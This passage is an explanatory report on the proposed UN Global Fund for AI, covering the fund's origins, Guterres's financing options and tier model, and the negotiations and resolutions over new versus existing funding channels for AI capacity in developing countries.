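# The Proposed UN Global Fund for AI

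## What the Global Fund for AI is and where it came from

The Global Fund for AI, called the "Global Fund on AI" in some official texts, is a proposed UN-linked fund that would help developing countries gain the basic skills, data, computing power and policy expertise they need to use artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and foundations would contribute voluntarily. The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023, recommended the fund in September 2024. Guterres set out a design in July 2025 and named a target of $3 billion at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

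The fund is still a proposal. In July 2026 Guterres announced that he would soon present recommendations for it and asked governments for their support, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). He is stepping down after a decade in office, as *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes, so much of the fundraising would fall to his successor.

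### What AI capacity consists of

"AI capacity-building" is the official phrase for helping a country gain what it needs to use, adapt and govern AI. One of the biggest obstacles is a lack of computing power, or "compute", meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI cites a company in the global South that spent $70 million on one three-month training run for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The company rented its chips; buying them would have cost many times more. The Advisory Body also found that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters is in a developing country. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure comes from a ranking of supercomputers, and the Advisory Body acknowledges in a footnote that most of them lack the graphics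 chips that advanced AI needs.

Missing data are a separate problem. Models learn from examples, which nobody has collected for large parts of the world. In health care, around half of the leading data sets come from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. A useful model for farming needs records of local climate, soil and crop management, which are often missing.

Even a country that never builds a model needs skilled people, such as ministry staff who can tell where a purchased AI system works and where it fails. Nobody can do much with AI without steady electricity and an Internet connection, which a third of humanity still lacks, as Guterres pointed out in July 2026. The Advisory Body calls basic digital infrastructure a prerequisite, but its list of things for the fund to buy includes neither power supply nor connectivity, so other sources would have to pay for them.

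Guterres's report, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), adds ready-made models, a national AI strategy and international cooperation to the list. He uses the term "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for the least a country needs of these things to begin using AI. He sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, from tier 0 ("AI nascent") to tier 4 ("AI developers"). A typical tier 0 country has unstable power, few structured data sets and either no national strategy or one without a plan for carrying it out. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no AI strategy.

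### Gifts, dues and what a resolution can do

UN members owe dues. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, approves the organisation's budget and divides the cost among the members. A state that falls two years behind can lose its vote. Voluntary contributions carry no such penalty. A state, company or foundation decides whether to give and how much, and it can stop. A pooled fund puts several donors' contributions into one account and spends them under shared rules, so each donor gives up some control over where its money goes.

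UN officials also distinguish "funding" from "financing". Funding is money the recipient never repays, such as a grant. Financing also includes loans, guarantees and equity, which can mean new debt for a poor country.

The Assembly's resolutions can be binding within the UN itself, where it can set dues, create a body or give the Secretary-General a task. But when it addresses states on a subject like AI, it can only recommend, and a government that votes in favour takes on no legal duty to spend anything. The Assembly could therefore create a Global Fund for AI by resolution, but the fund might still receive no money.

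Governments had passed two resolutions on AI before the Advisory Body finished its work. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265 of March 2024, which more than 120 states co-sponsored, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. It concerns safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and its themes include safety, human rights and help for developing countries. China led the second, resolution 78/311 of July 2024, which is entirely about capacity-building. The two leading AI powers had each sponsored the aim of helping poorer countries before anyone asked them to pay for it, but neither resolution set up a fund. Two months after the July vote, the Advisory Body still found no global fund with "the scale and mandate" for the job, as Guterres recorded in his 2025 report.

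### Recommendation 5

The Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries, drawn from government, business and civil society. The United Nations appointed them to serve in a personal capacity for twelve months. They published their final report on 19 September 2024. It represents a majority consensus, so no member had to agree with every point, and it does not imply that any member's employer endorsed it. The proposed fund therefore had expert backing but no pledges. Guterres fully supported all seven of the report's recommendations in a video message, the text of which is in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*.

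The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed the fund in its Recommendation 5. The fund's purpose is "to put a floor under the AI divide", which means helping those furthest behind without changing the position of those ahead. The Body expressly declined to promise computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get. "The answer may not always be more compute," it wrote, and it pointed to existing machines that were built for peak use and could do more.

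The fund also has two diplomatic aims. The Advisory Body hoped that joint work on AI capacity would create habits of cooperation and ease geopolitical competition. It also hoped that countries with different regulations would have a reason to develop common templates for governing data and models. It did not explain how strong that reason would be, or whether a country that rejected the templates could still draw on the fund.

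The recommendation has five headings for spending:

- shared computing for AI developers whose countries lack it and cannot afford to buy it, so that they can train models or fine-tune them (train an existing model further, for instance on local data);
- sandboxes, which are controlled settings for trying out AI systems, along with tools for testing and comparing models;
- governance, safety and interoperability tools that could work in any country;
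- data sets, and research into combining data and models for projects that serve the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's 17 development goals for 2030;
- a repository of AI models and curated data sets for the same goals.

The Advisory Body said a "relatively modest fund" could provide enough shared compute to train small and medium-sized models, such as one that teaches farmers in their local language. Developers would book time on the machines and pay reasonable fees towards the upkeep. The fund would also pay for high-quality data sets in fields where no company has a commercial reason to make them. Most of this would serve developers and researchers, or everyone. National governments are less prominent as recipients than in Guterres's 2025 design, which starts from what each country lacks.

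An independent governing structure would run the fund. Its board would include people from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies, and would receive scientific advice through, for example, a new international panel on AI. The fund would monitor the effects of its spending. As examples of how the fund could work, the Advisory Body pointed to Gavi, which finances vaccines; the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has pooled money against those diseases since 2002; and CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states share equipment none would build alone. It also mentioned commercial platforms that rent out computing time.

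The Advisory Body did not say how many seats each group would have on the fund's board or which groups could outvote others. It did not specify an amount of money in the recommendation or the paragraphs explaining it. The plan was for a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat to work out the fund's structure, seek comments from governments, industry and civil society, and pay for first projects within six months of establishment.

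### Help in kind

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted the fund to collect in-kind contributions as well as cash. Donors, including companies, would give computing time, training, data or expertise, which the fund would make available below market cost. This is practical because scarce resources often take a long time to buy, and a data centre can lend its idle hours cheaply. But those hours may still carry a high list price, so a total that mixes cash with in-kind help can overstate what donors have given up.

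Dependence is a harder problem. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that contributions from dominant technology firms would not free countries from foreign infrastructure. (The article credits the fund to the UN's newer scientific panel, but the Advisory Body had proposed it in 2024.) A country might gain access to AI but little control over it. How serious this objection is depends on what the firms contribute. Cloud credits run out, and a ministry that has built a service on them must then pay the provider or rebuild. But a country can keep using a data set in a local language, or an open model that anyone may copy, after the donor leaves.

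### The capacity development network

The Advisory Body meant the fund to work with a network, proposed in its Recommendation 4, of training and research centres that have ties to the UN, ideally with at least one or two in each region. The centres would teach public officials to govern AI and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to trainers, data and compute. They would also offer online courses, as well as fellowships at universities or technology companies. An office at the UN would broker computing time between centres. The Advisory Body called this a "distributed-CERN", in which many sites share their resources instead of gathering hardware and talent in one place.

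In the original plan, the fund would send part of its money through these centres, so the two proposals relied on each other. The network has since moved faster than the fund. By July 2026, more than 20 countries, including China, had put forward their own centres to join such a network with UN support, according to Global Issues. One likely reason is that a government can nominate an institution it already has and keep it at home, whereas paying into a pooled fund means handing over money for others to allocate.

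### What governments asked for in paragraph 63

On 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its report, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, as an annex to General Assembly resolution 79/1. Paragraph 63 covers paying for AI capacity. In it, governments stress the importance of more investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", but offer none of their own. They then make a request, reproduced on the United Nations' online tracker for the Compact, in which almost every phrase limits what they were agreeing to.

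- **"We request the Secretary-General".** The task falls to Guterres. No state takes on a duty.
- **"in consultation with potential contributors and the United Nations system".** He must talk to those who might pay and to the agencies that might carry out the work. The countries that would receive the help go unmentioned.
- **"to develop innovative voluntary financing options".** Options are a menu, from which the Assembly may choose nothing. "Voluntary" excludes dues, and "financing" lets in loans as well as grants. "Innovative" invites sources beyond ordinary aid budgets. Guterres later suggested, among other things, that large technology platforms donate a tiny percentage of the value of their transactions.
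- **"take into account the recommendations".** These are the Advisory Body's recommendations "on a Global Fund on AI", and this is the only place where the request mentions a fund. Guterres had to consider the idea. He was free to change it or advise against it.
- **"complementary to relevant United Nations funding mechanisms".** Whatever he proposed had to fit beside the UN's existing funds, such as the Joint SDG Fund, which pools donors' money for development work.
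- **"for consideration by the General Assembly at the seventy-ninth session".** The session ran until September 2025. Considering a proposal commits the Assembly to no decision on it.

This wording is more cautious than paragraph 56 of the same agreement, which the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI quoted in its slides on the Compact. There, governments "commit to" establish a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance within the UN. Both ideas come from the same list of seven recommendations as the fund, so negotiators evidently knew how to write a firm commitment and chose weaker wording for the fund. In line with that difference, the panel has moved faster. Its 40 experts began their first three-year term in February 2026, according to Mills, while five months later Guterres was still preparing recommendations on the fund.

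Governments had asked Guterres for options, and he gave them several in his July 2025 report, putting a pooled Global Fund for AI first. The United Nations' tracker lists the submission of that report as the only milestone for this part of paragraph 63 and marks it as completed.

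## The case for a new pooled fund

Supporters of the Global Fund for AI begin with the limits of private investment. In the United Nations report of July 2025, Guterres argues that the countries with the least AI capacity offer investors too little profit for the risk, so grants must provide the basic minimum that private money will not. He proposes a new fund to pool these grants. The pooled fund needs a separate argument, because countries can receive grants without a new fund.

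### Why investors stay away

A company that builds a small data centre needs customers who will pay for computing time. It may find hardly any in a tier 0 country, where the power fails and few firms or ministries employ anyone who could use the machines. Guterres writes that "risk-adjusted" returns, meaning profits discounted for the risk of loss, are often too low at tiers 0 and 1 to attract enough private investment. Ordinary loans don't solve this problem, because the borrower has to repay them whether or not the project earns anything.

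The shortage also makes itself worse. Engineers leave a country that has no machines to work on, and without engineers nobody creates the services that would keep a data centre busy. Guterres expects grants to break this cycle. A country that has some staff, data and computing power becomes a better candidate for development loans, and its own demand starts to attract investors.

In July 2026, Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had been nearly half a trillion dollars the previous year, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison, but gave no figure for it.

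The case for grants depends on benefits that an investor cannot charge for. Low returns are not enough, since some projects earn little because they would do little good. Guterres lists several such benefits in the 2025 report: officials who know enough to write sound AI rules, trials in public services, local data sets, skilled jobs that give graduates a reason to stay, and an informed voice in talks on AI standards. These are plausible, but he does not estimate their value or compare them with what the same money would achieve in clinics or schools. He also names domestic revenue, alongside aid and philanthropy, as a way to pay for the minimum, so he does not treat foreign grants as the only option. The poorest governments, however, have little revenue to spare.

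### Five tiers and a minimum

Guterres ties the kind of money a country can attract to its tier of AI maturity.

| Tier | What a typical country has | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unstable power, scarce data, very few specialists | Domestic revenue, aid, philanthropy |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Often a national strategy; basic computing in universities or government; first trials in health, education or farming | Domestic revenue, aid, philanthropy |
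| 2, "AI ready" | Mid-sized computing such as a national data centre; a strategy in operation; some start-ups | A blend of philanthropy, development banks and public-private partnerships |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | Stable power, advanced cloud services, AI in wide use | A similar blend, with more scope for investors |
| 4, "AI developers" | Its own large general-purpose models and frontier research | Private shares and loans |

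To move from tier 0 to tier 1, a country needs the "minimum irreducible AI capacity". This includes a small amount of local computing equipment, supplemented by rented cloud services, and the ability to adapt models that others have trained. The country also needs a national strategy with a timetable, and a national AI centre to manage the shared machines and lead the training. Guterres expects the minimum to be about the same size in most countries at first, despite their different populations and economies.

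This minimum is modest when divided among the likely recipients. Guterres expects tiers 0 and 1 to consist mostly of least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states, and 92 UN members fall into at least one of those groups. If all 92 shared $1 billion to $3 billion equally, each would receive about $11 million to $33 million, less than half the $70 million that one company in the global South spent on a single training run. The first group of recipients would be smaller, so each share would be larger, but the money would still go towards adapting existing models, with little prospect of building a large one.

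Adapting existing models may be enough for a good deal of useful work. In November 2026 the UN's new scientific panel on AI published a brief on the capabilities countries need. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that countries can benefit without developing frontier models, and that applications built for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. It also found that many systems perform much worse in underrepresented languages, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of these languages. A country that only buys access to these systems gets the same faults. It could at least find them by using test questions written by native speakers, which costs far less than training a model.

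Guterres gives no numerical thresholds for the tiers and doesn't name the countries in any of them, so governments could disagree over which countries qualify for help and when a country has moved up a tier.

### From grants to a pooled fund

Guterres wants donors to pool their grants partly to reduce administrative work for poor countries. A ministry with three staff can deal with one fund more easily than with a dozen donors who each want their own application and accounts. His case also rests on coverage, because donors favour particular regions. Even if an announced fund for Africa reached the whole continent, dozens of vulnerable countries elsewhere could still go without.

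He also repeats the Advisory Body's doubts about the UN's existing funds. The Joint SDG Fund, for example, has trouble raising private money and limited expertise in AI, and UN funds of this kind do not always pay national governments directly. These are reasons for a specialised fund, though a donor might ask why the UN could not hire AI experts and change the payment rules instead.

Outside the UN, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) also raises the idea of a pooled fund. It includes a plan to link regional training hubs, shared computing and multilingual data sets with "a voluntary trust fund or credit mechanism". Under this plan, a pooled fund is only one way to pay for access.

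### The climate comparison and calls from developing countries

Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who sat on the Advisory Body, argued that the need was urgent. Without a global AI fund, she said, "we risk going down the same route as we did with climate change" (*UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*, Inquirer.net, 2024). She complained that developed countries had acted on climate change while leaving the global South without the means to do so.

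The comparison with climate finance is most useful as a warning about timing. If rich countries wait until AI has reshaped their own economies before they help poorer ones, the poorer ones will have further to catch up. The comparison is weaker as a moral argument. Poor countries can claim climate money partly because richer ones caused most of the damage, whereas most of the AI divide consists of benefits that have yet to arrive. Sceptics can also point out that a Global Fund for AI would add to the many funds that already exist, and Guterres himself cites the fragmentation of green and climate funds as a problem.

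Developing countries have called for the same kind of help. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics chips. The summit's closing statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South.

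Similar calls came up at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, which drew delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs' summary notes appeals for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. These appeals are good evidence of demand for help. They do little to show demand for this particular fund, because neither account mentions it and regional pools of chips could exist without it.

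### How the fund would work

In the United Nations report, Guterres models the fund on the UN's existing multi-donor trust funds. An administrative agent, which he does not name, would run the fund and handle its money. A steering committee of donors, UN agencies and others, including representatives of recipient countries, would guide its decisions. Independent technical panels would assess proposals. A separate advisory group would let smaller donors and civil society comment, "without undue preponderance of commercial interests".

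Guterres also borrows from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Under that model, a committee in each country would work with the national authorities to draw up a plan for AI capacity. A panel of AI experts would review the plan, and the fund would approve a grant. The country would receive the money in stages as it reached agreed milestones.

Like the Advisory Body before him, Guterres does not say how many votes each group would have. A committee that includes the largest donors can outvote or ignore an advisory group. A technology company that gave a large sum could ask for a seat on that committee as a donor, and the proposal contains no rule against it.

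Guterres wants the fund to publish its contributions, its decisions and a yearly account of results. Independent evaluators would follow the work while it was under way. But he proposes to report spending only "in the aggregate", so outsiders could learn that the fund had approved a data centre but not whether it cost too much.

#### Payment by results

Performance-based grants release money when a country reaches a target. They reassure donors, since a government that does nothing gets no further payments. But a tier 0 government has few staff and little cash, so it may miss a target because it lacks the capacity the grant is meant to build. Guterres acknowledges that traditional grants, which are paid against a proposal and a budget, are valuable because they let such countries plan ahead. He does not say how the fund would combine the two methods. One sensible arrangement would be to pay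 for the first staff and equipment in advance and tie later payments to results.

Choosing the targets is also difficult. A national AI strategy is easy to check, but a government can publish one to collect a payment and never carry it out. Counts of chips and trainees have a similar flaw. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary of the scientific panel's brief, figures for computing power, models and training "tell only part of the story". Better targets would measure use, such as whether a crop-disease system still works for farmers a year after its launch, but those results take longer to appear.

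#### Time limit and exit

Guterres suggests that the fund spend quickly, work towards set goals and close once it has met them. This may reassure donors who fear paying for a permanent bureaucracy, but someone must still pay the electricity bills and engineers' salaries after the fund closes. The fund mainly aims to move countries from tier 0 to tier 1, and Guterres says that private investors avoid tier 1 countries too. He expects tier 1 countries to have better access to development finance, which would mostly mean loans, and national budgets would have to cover the rest.

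### How much, and how fast

Guterres proposes an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion. It would help a first group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years, and help some others advance towards tier 2. He does not say how many countries the money would help or what the cost per country would be, so readers cannot check from the report whether the amount is appropriate.

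The proposal amounts to between $250 million a year ($1 billion over four years) and $1.5 billion a year ($3 billion over two years). Even the higher figure is only about 0.3 per cent of the half a trillion dollars that Guterres cited for one year of private investment in AI infrastructure.

By February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was seeking $3 billion, the top of his earlier range. He told the New Delhi summit that this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, and a small price for spreading AI in a way that would also benefit the businesses building it, according to the United Nations. Malay Mail (2026) reported that he asked technology leaders to support the fund, whereas his 2025 design had relied mainly on governments and foundations. The comparison is correct for any company with revenue above $300 billion, but it only shows that such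 a company could afford to give.

### Where the money would come from

The United Nations report proposes grants from governments and foundations as the fund's "backbone", with each giving according to its means. Grants are the simplest source and best suit tier 0 countries, because nobody has to repay them. But they depend on aid budgets, and Guterres concedes that governments are under growing fiscal pressure, so he also proposes several less common sources.

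A group of large technology platforms would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions, or one to five cents on a $100 purchase. Raising $1 billion would require $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate and $2 trillion at the higher rate. Raising $3 billion would require $30 trillion and $6 trillion, respectively.

Guterres says that shareholders would barely notice the cost, but that depends on how much of each transaction the platform keeps. If a payment company earns $2 on a $100 purchase, a donation of one to five cents would take 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of its revenue from the sale, and a larger share of its profit. A company that gave would also bear a cost that its rivals could avoid, which is a good reason to recruit a whole group at once. Guterres cites as an inspiration the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency, but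 governments impose that charge by law, while his version would be voluntary. He also leaves open which transactions would count.

**Digital assets.** Cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services could make small donations on their transactions in the same way. Guterres thinks this is fitting because many of these services, like AI, use a lot of computing power. But this similarity gives exchanges no particular reason to donate, and their trading volumes can fall sharply from one year to the next.

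The fund could pay for part of a project while a multilateral development bank, such as the World Bank, lends the rest. A $10 million grant and a $30 million loan would fund a $40 million project and create $30 million of debt. This suits a country that is close to tier 2 and can expect some income from the project. For a tier 0 country, it brings back the problem that led Guterres to call for grants.

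**AI development bonds** would copy the bonds that pay for vaccines through Gavi. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. A treasury manager, in Gavi's case the World Bank, sells bonds backed by those pledges and passes on the proceeds at once. The donors' yearly payments repay the investors. If ten governments each pledged $10 million a year for 20 years, the total would be $2 billion, and a four-year fund could spend much of it within that time. Interest would take some of the rest. Bonds bring spending forward without increasing what donors give. Guterres recommends them for data centres, but the chips in those centres would be obsolete long before donors made their last payment.

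In a debt-for-AI swap, a creditor government would cancel some of a poor country's debt if that country invested an equivalent amount in AI capacity. A country that owes $50 million, for example, would spend that money at home on training, computing and institutions instead of sending it abroad. Guterres describes this as immediate fiscal relief, yet the budget as a whole is no better off if the government must spend every dollar it saves. Keeping the money in the country is a real gain, but the finance minister cannot use it for hospitals. And if the country was never going to repay the debt in full, the swap would commit it to spending that it would otherwise have avoided.

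Guterres also considers using grants to reduce the risk for investors in local AI companies. He expects this to work only once a country has the minimum capacity, which fits his argument about low returns.

### A platform for funders and a matching service

Guterres pairs the fund with two other measures, both also open to countries at higher tiers. One is a coordination platform for governments, foundations and banks that finance AI capacity. It would hold no money for projects, and each funder would keep control of its own spending. Major donors would meet every quarter to compare plans, so that two of them did not pay for the same training course while a neighbouring country got none. The platform could also keep a list of projects ready for investment, agree on common measures of success and publish a yearly review. Its weakness is that donors could attend the meetings without changing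 their plans.

The other measure is a matching service for in-kind contributions. A country would state what it needs, such as computing time or courses for civil servants, and the service would look for a company or institution willing to provide it. Companies would charge at cost or below the market price, in Guterres's words, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". The help would be partly a business deal, and a government would need enough expertise to judge its terms.

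His evidence that help in kind works is a German programme that trains officials in AI policy. He reports that more than 87 per cent of its graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". The figure is hard to interpret because a single official does not implement a national strategy, and governments that send people on such a course may already have one under way. Without a comparison with similar countries that did not take part, it is weak evidence of the training's effect.

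Neither measure depends on the fund. Guterres writes that the platform would be useful whatever the fund's size, because much of the financing would happen outside the fund. A government that shares his aims but distrusts a new pooled fund could therefore back both measures without paying into it.

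## The case for existing channels, and what governments agreed

A government can agree with Guterres that poor countries need grants for AI and still see no need for a new fund. UN agencies already run digital programmes, development banks already pay for digital infrastructure, and donor governments choose their own aid projects. Most public statements of this view are about digital aid or UN bodies in general. They suggest how a government or company might judge the Global Fund for AI, but that government or company could take a different position on the fund itself.

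### The argument for using what exists

The two sides confronted each other most directly in late 2025, at a review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process that began in 2003 to spread the benefits of digital technology. The G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, wanted new financial mechanisms for digital infrastructure and capacity-building, according to Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025). The United States opposed creating any. The European Union and others preferred to coordinate existing development finance and use it better.

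The European preference has some precedent. Governments recognised in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (resolution 80/173, 2025) that development banks and public money had helped build networks in areas "considered commercially unviable". Guterres bases his case for grants on the same kind of market failure. A bank that already has staff and auditors in a country can add AI to a project without first building an organisation. It can also finance electricity, cables and a computing centre together, whereas the Advisory Body left power and connectivity off its list of purchases for the fund.

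But figures in the same resolution weaken this argument. Internet use rose from just over 15 per cent of the world's people in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025, yet it stands at 23 per cent in low-income countries and 94 per cent in high-income ones. After two decades of existing channels, the poorest countries, which the fund is meant to help first, remain far behind, though nobody can say whether a dedicated fund would have done better.

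Critics can also object to the overhead. Guterres's design has several committees and outside evaluators, and a fund that closes after a few years would have little time to recover the cost of setting them up. An existing agency would save only part of that cost, because it already has accountants, lawyers and country offices but would still need people who can judge an AI proposal.

Competition for money may be a more serious problem. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) describes a UN that is cutting its workforce and moving staff to cheaper cities. Its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has a central role in the UN's AI work, had secured only a handful of permanent posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding. The new fund would therefore seek money from some of the same donors as the office that promotes it.

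A donor also has more control over its own programme. It picks the countries and projects, and can change course when it dislikes the results, whereas in a pooled fund it shares those decisions with other members of a committee. One example of a donor-run programme is Pax Silica, which the United States leads to secure supplies of chips and rare earths. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the State Department invited applications for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million. The first project would track shipments through Panama's ports. Washington decides where the money goes, but the money serves trade security and is no substitute for AI training in a poor country.

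Mishra and Manger also worry about control, but their concern is that technology companies could turn large contributions into political influence or privileged access to new markets. They do not reject a Global Fund for AI, but they want safeguards against this in any voluntary scheme, including the fund. Manger works for the German foreign ministry but wrote in a personal capacity, so her view is not evidence of Germany's position.

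In 2025 CCIA, a trade association for computer, Internet and telecommunications companies, made a narrower version of the argument about duplication, urging the UN to build on existing international work rather than repeat it. It was commenting on the UN's planned scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and took no position on the fund. Some companies share the fund's broader aim. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Barbados summit in November 2026 that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But Microsoft sells AI services, so it would benefit from faster adoption whether or not it paid into a fund.

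### What the United States has opposed

American officials have repeatedly attacked the UN's role in AI, though mostly over rules. The United States voiced its opposition at a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026, two days after Guterres asked for $3 billion at a summit in New Delhi, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He also warned against "bureaucracies and centralised control", AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

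These remarks do not establish how the United States views the fund. Buying computing time and training officials would impose no rules on American companies. American officials might accept the training but object to the common templates for data and models that the Advisory Body hoped for, which they could see as an indirect form of global governance.

American funding policy is more relevant. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that the United States opposed new mechanisms for digital finance in December 2025, and that Trump has directed officials to leave several global bodies and slash funding for others. An American contribution to a pooled UN fund therefore looks unlikely, at least under this administration. But the United States hasn't withdrawn from the UN's AI work. Tanner and colleagues note that it took part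 in the July 2026 Dialogue at working level, where a White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth.

### Resolution 79/325

On 26 August 2025, the month after Guterres published his financing options, governments adopted resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which created the scientific panel and the Dialogue. The resolution mentions neither the fund nor Guterres's report. It had a different purpose, so the omission is not a rejection. Three of its paragraphs still bear on who should pay for AI capacity.

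Paragraph 4(b) puts "capacity gaps" on the Dialogue's agenda, "with a view to leveraging existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms". The aims include access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries. The paragraph only lists a subject for discussion, so a delegate could still raise the fund under this heading, but the wording points towards institutions that already exist.

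In paragraph 9, governments encourage UN agencies to draw on the work of the panel and the Dialogue when they help countries with AI. The agencies are to do research, report on progress and provide "tailored assistance", all "within their respective mandates and resources". An agency that wants to train a ministry's staff must therefore pay for the training from its own budget or raise the money.

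The voluntary contributions in paragraph 11 are for the panel and the Dialogue. Governments encourage states, companies, financial institutions and foundations to support the two bodies, for instance by paying for delegates from developing countries to travel. Contributors must make their gifts public. Almost any of these donors could also give to a Global Fund for AI, so the resolution gives them another request to consider.

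#### How the wording changed

Costa Rica and Spain, which led the talks, opened them with a paper in February 2025. A first full draft followed on 19 March and a revision on 15 May, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The language on capacity changed most in June. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, dated 4 June, the entry on capacity is just "capacity gaps". The third revision, published on 24 June, contains the full reference to existing mechanisms and a new paragraph on UN agencies. The fourth, published on 17 July, has softer wording on the agencies.

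| Version | Capacity on the Dialogue's agenda | Help from UN agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision, 4 June | "Capacity gaps" | No paragraph |
| Third revision, 24 June | Capacity gaps, with a view to "leveraging existing" mechanisms | The panel and Dialogue "shall contribute" alongside agencies, which keep to their own mandates and resources |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Same as the third | Governments "encourage" agencies to take the panel's and Dialogue's work into account, within the same limits |
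| Adopted text, 26 August | Same as the fourth | Almost the same as the fourth |

Developing countries gained something from the June change, which replaced a vague heading with a list that includes computing power and skills. The same sentence tied that list to existing mechanisms. Negotiators had the wording by 24 June, before Guterres published his report in July, so it was not an answer to the report. But they already knew of the Advisory Body's proposal from the previous September, and they kept the wording after his report came out.

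Supporters of the fund also lost a chance to write it into a General Assembly resolution. The third revision provided for a separate resolution on AI governance, to be ready before a review of the Global Digital Compact. CADE notes that this idea was contentious. The fourth revision replaced the resolution with a declaration, and under the adopted text, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will only consult governments on "common understandings". Supporters can still raise the fund in those consultations, but an agreement reached there would carry less weight than a resolution.

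### The December 2025 compromise

Governments returned to the subject on 17 December 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/173 by consensus at the end of the Information Society review. The Assembly reaffirmed an earlier call for governments, development banks and companies to plan and coordinate investment in digital infrastructure. It also called on international financial organisations and development partners to routinely include digital technology in their concessional finance, meaning grants and loans on easier terms than commercial banks offer.

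Developing countries did get the word "new" into the resolution. In paragraph 66, governments ask lenders and donors to support national digital plans "through existing and new mechanisms" for infrastructure, connectivity and digital services. But paragraph 85, on AI capacity, repeats the language of resolution 79/325 and refers only to existing UN and multi-stakeholder mechanisms. Four months after the first resolution, governments accepted the possibility of new finance for digital networks but left it out of the paragraph on AI. Paragraph 85 doesn't forbid an AI fund, but the fund's supporters can't cite it as approval.

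Governments then referred the argument over new mechanisms to a task force. Paragraph 67 invites the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, to set it up with other UN bodies "within existing resources". The task force will assess gaps in digital finance, recommend improvements and monitor financial commitments. Its findings go to a UN commission in 2027. If the task force concludes that existing finance is inadequate, that would help the G77, but governments have promised no money in response. According to Global Partners Digital, the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, criticised the plan for lacking a serious framework and failing to bring in outside expertise.

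The G77 had also sought stronger commitments on AI capacity and technology transfer. The European Union and others resisted giving one technology special treatment and wanted the text to follow the Compact. In paragraph 86, governments agreed to ask the UN's working group on AI to list the UN system's existing training and other capacity programmes, identify gaps and address them, for example with a fellowship for government officials. The group was to report to the July 2026 Dialogue. This inventory is a sensible first step for anyone who thinks existing channels are enough, but the request for it suggests that governments were praising those channels before they had a full account of what they offered.

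Governments made firmer commitments to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on Internet policy. In the same resolution, they made the forum permanent, provided for "appropriate staffing and resources" under UN budget procedures, and asked Guterres for a plan to secure its funding. Agreement was probably easier because the forum is far cheaper than a multibillion-dollar fund, but the resolution's paragraphs on AI contain nothing comparable.

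### "Encouraged by the General Assembly"

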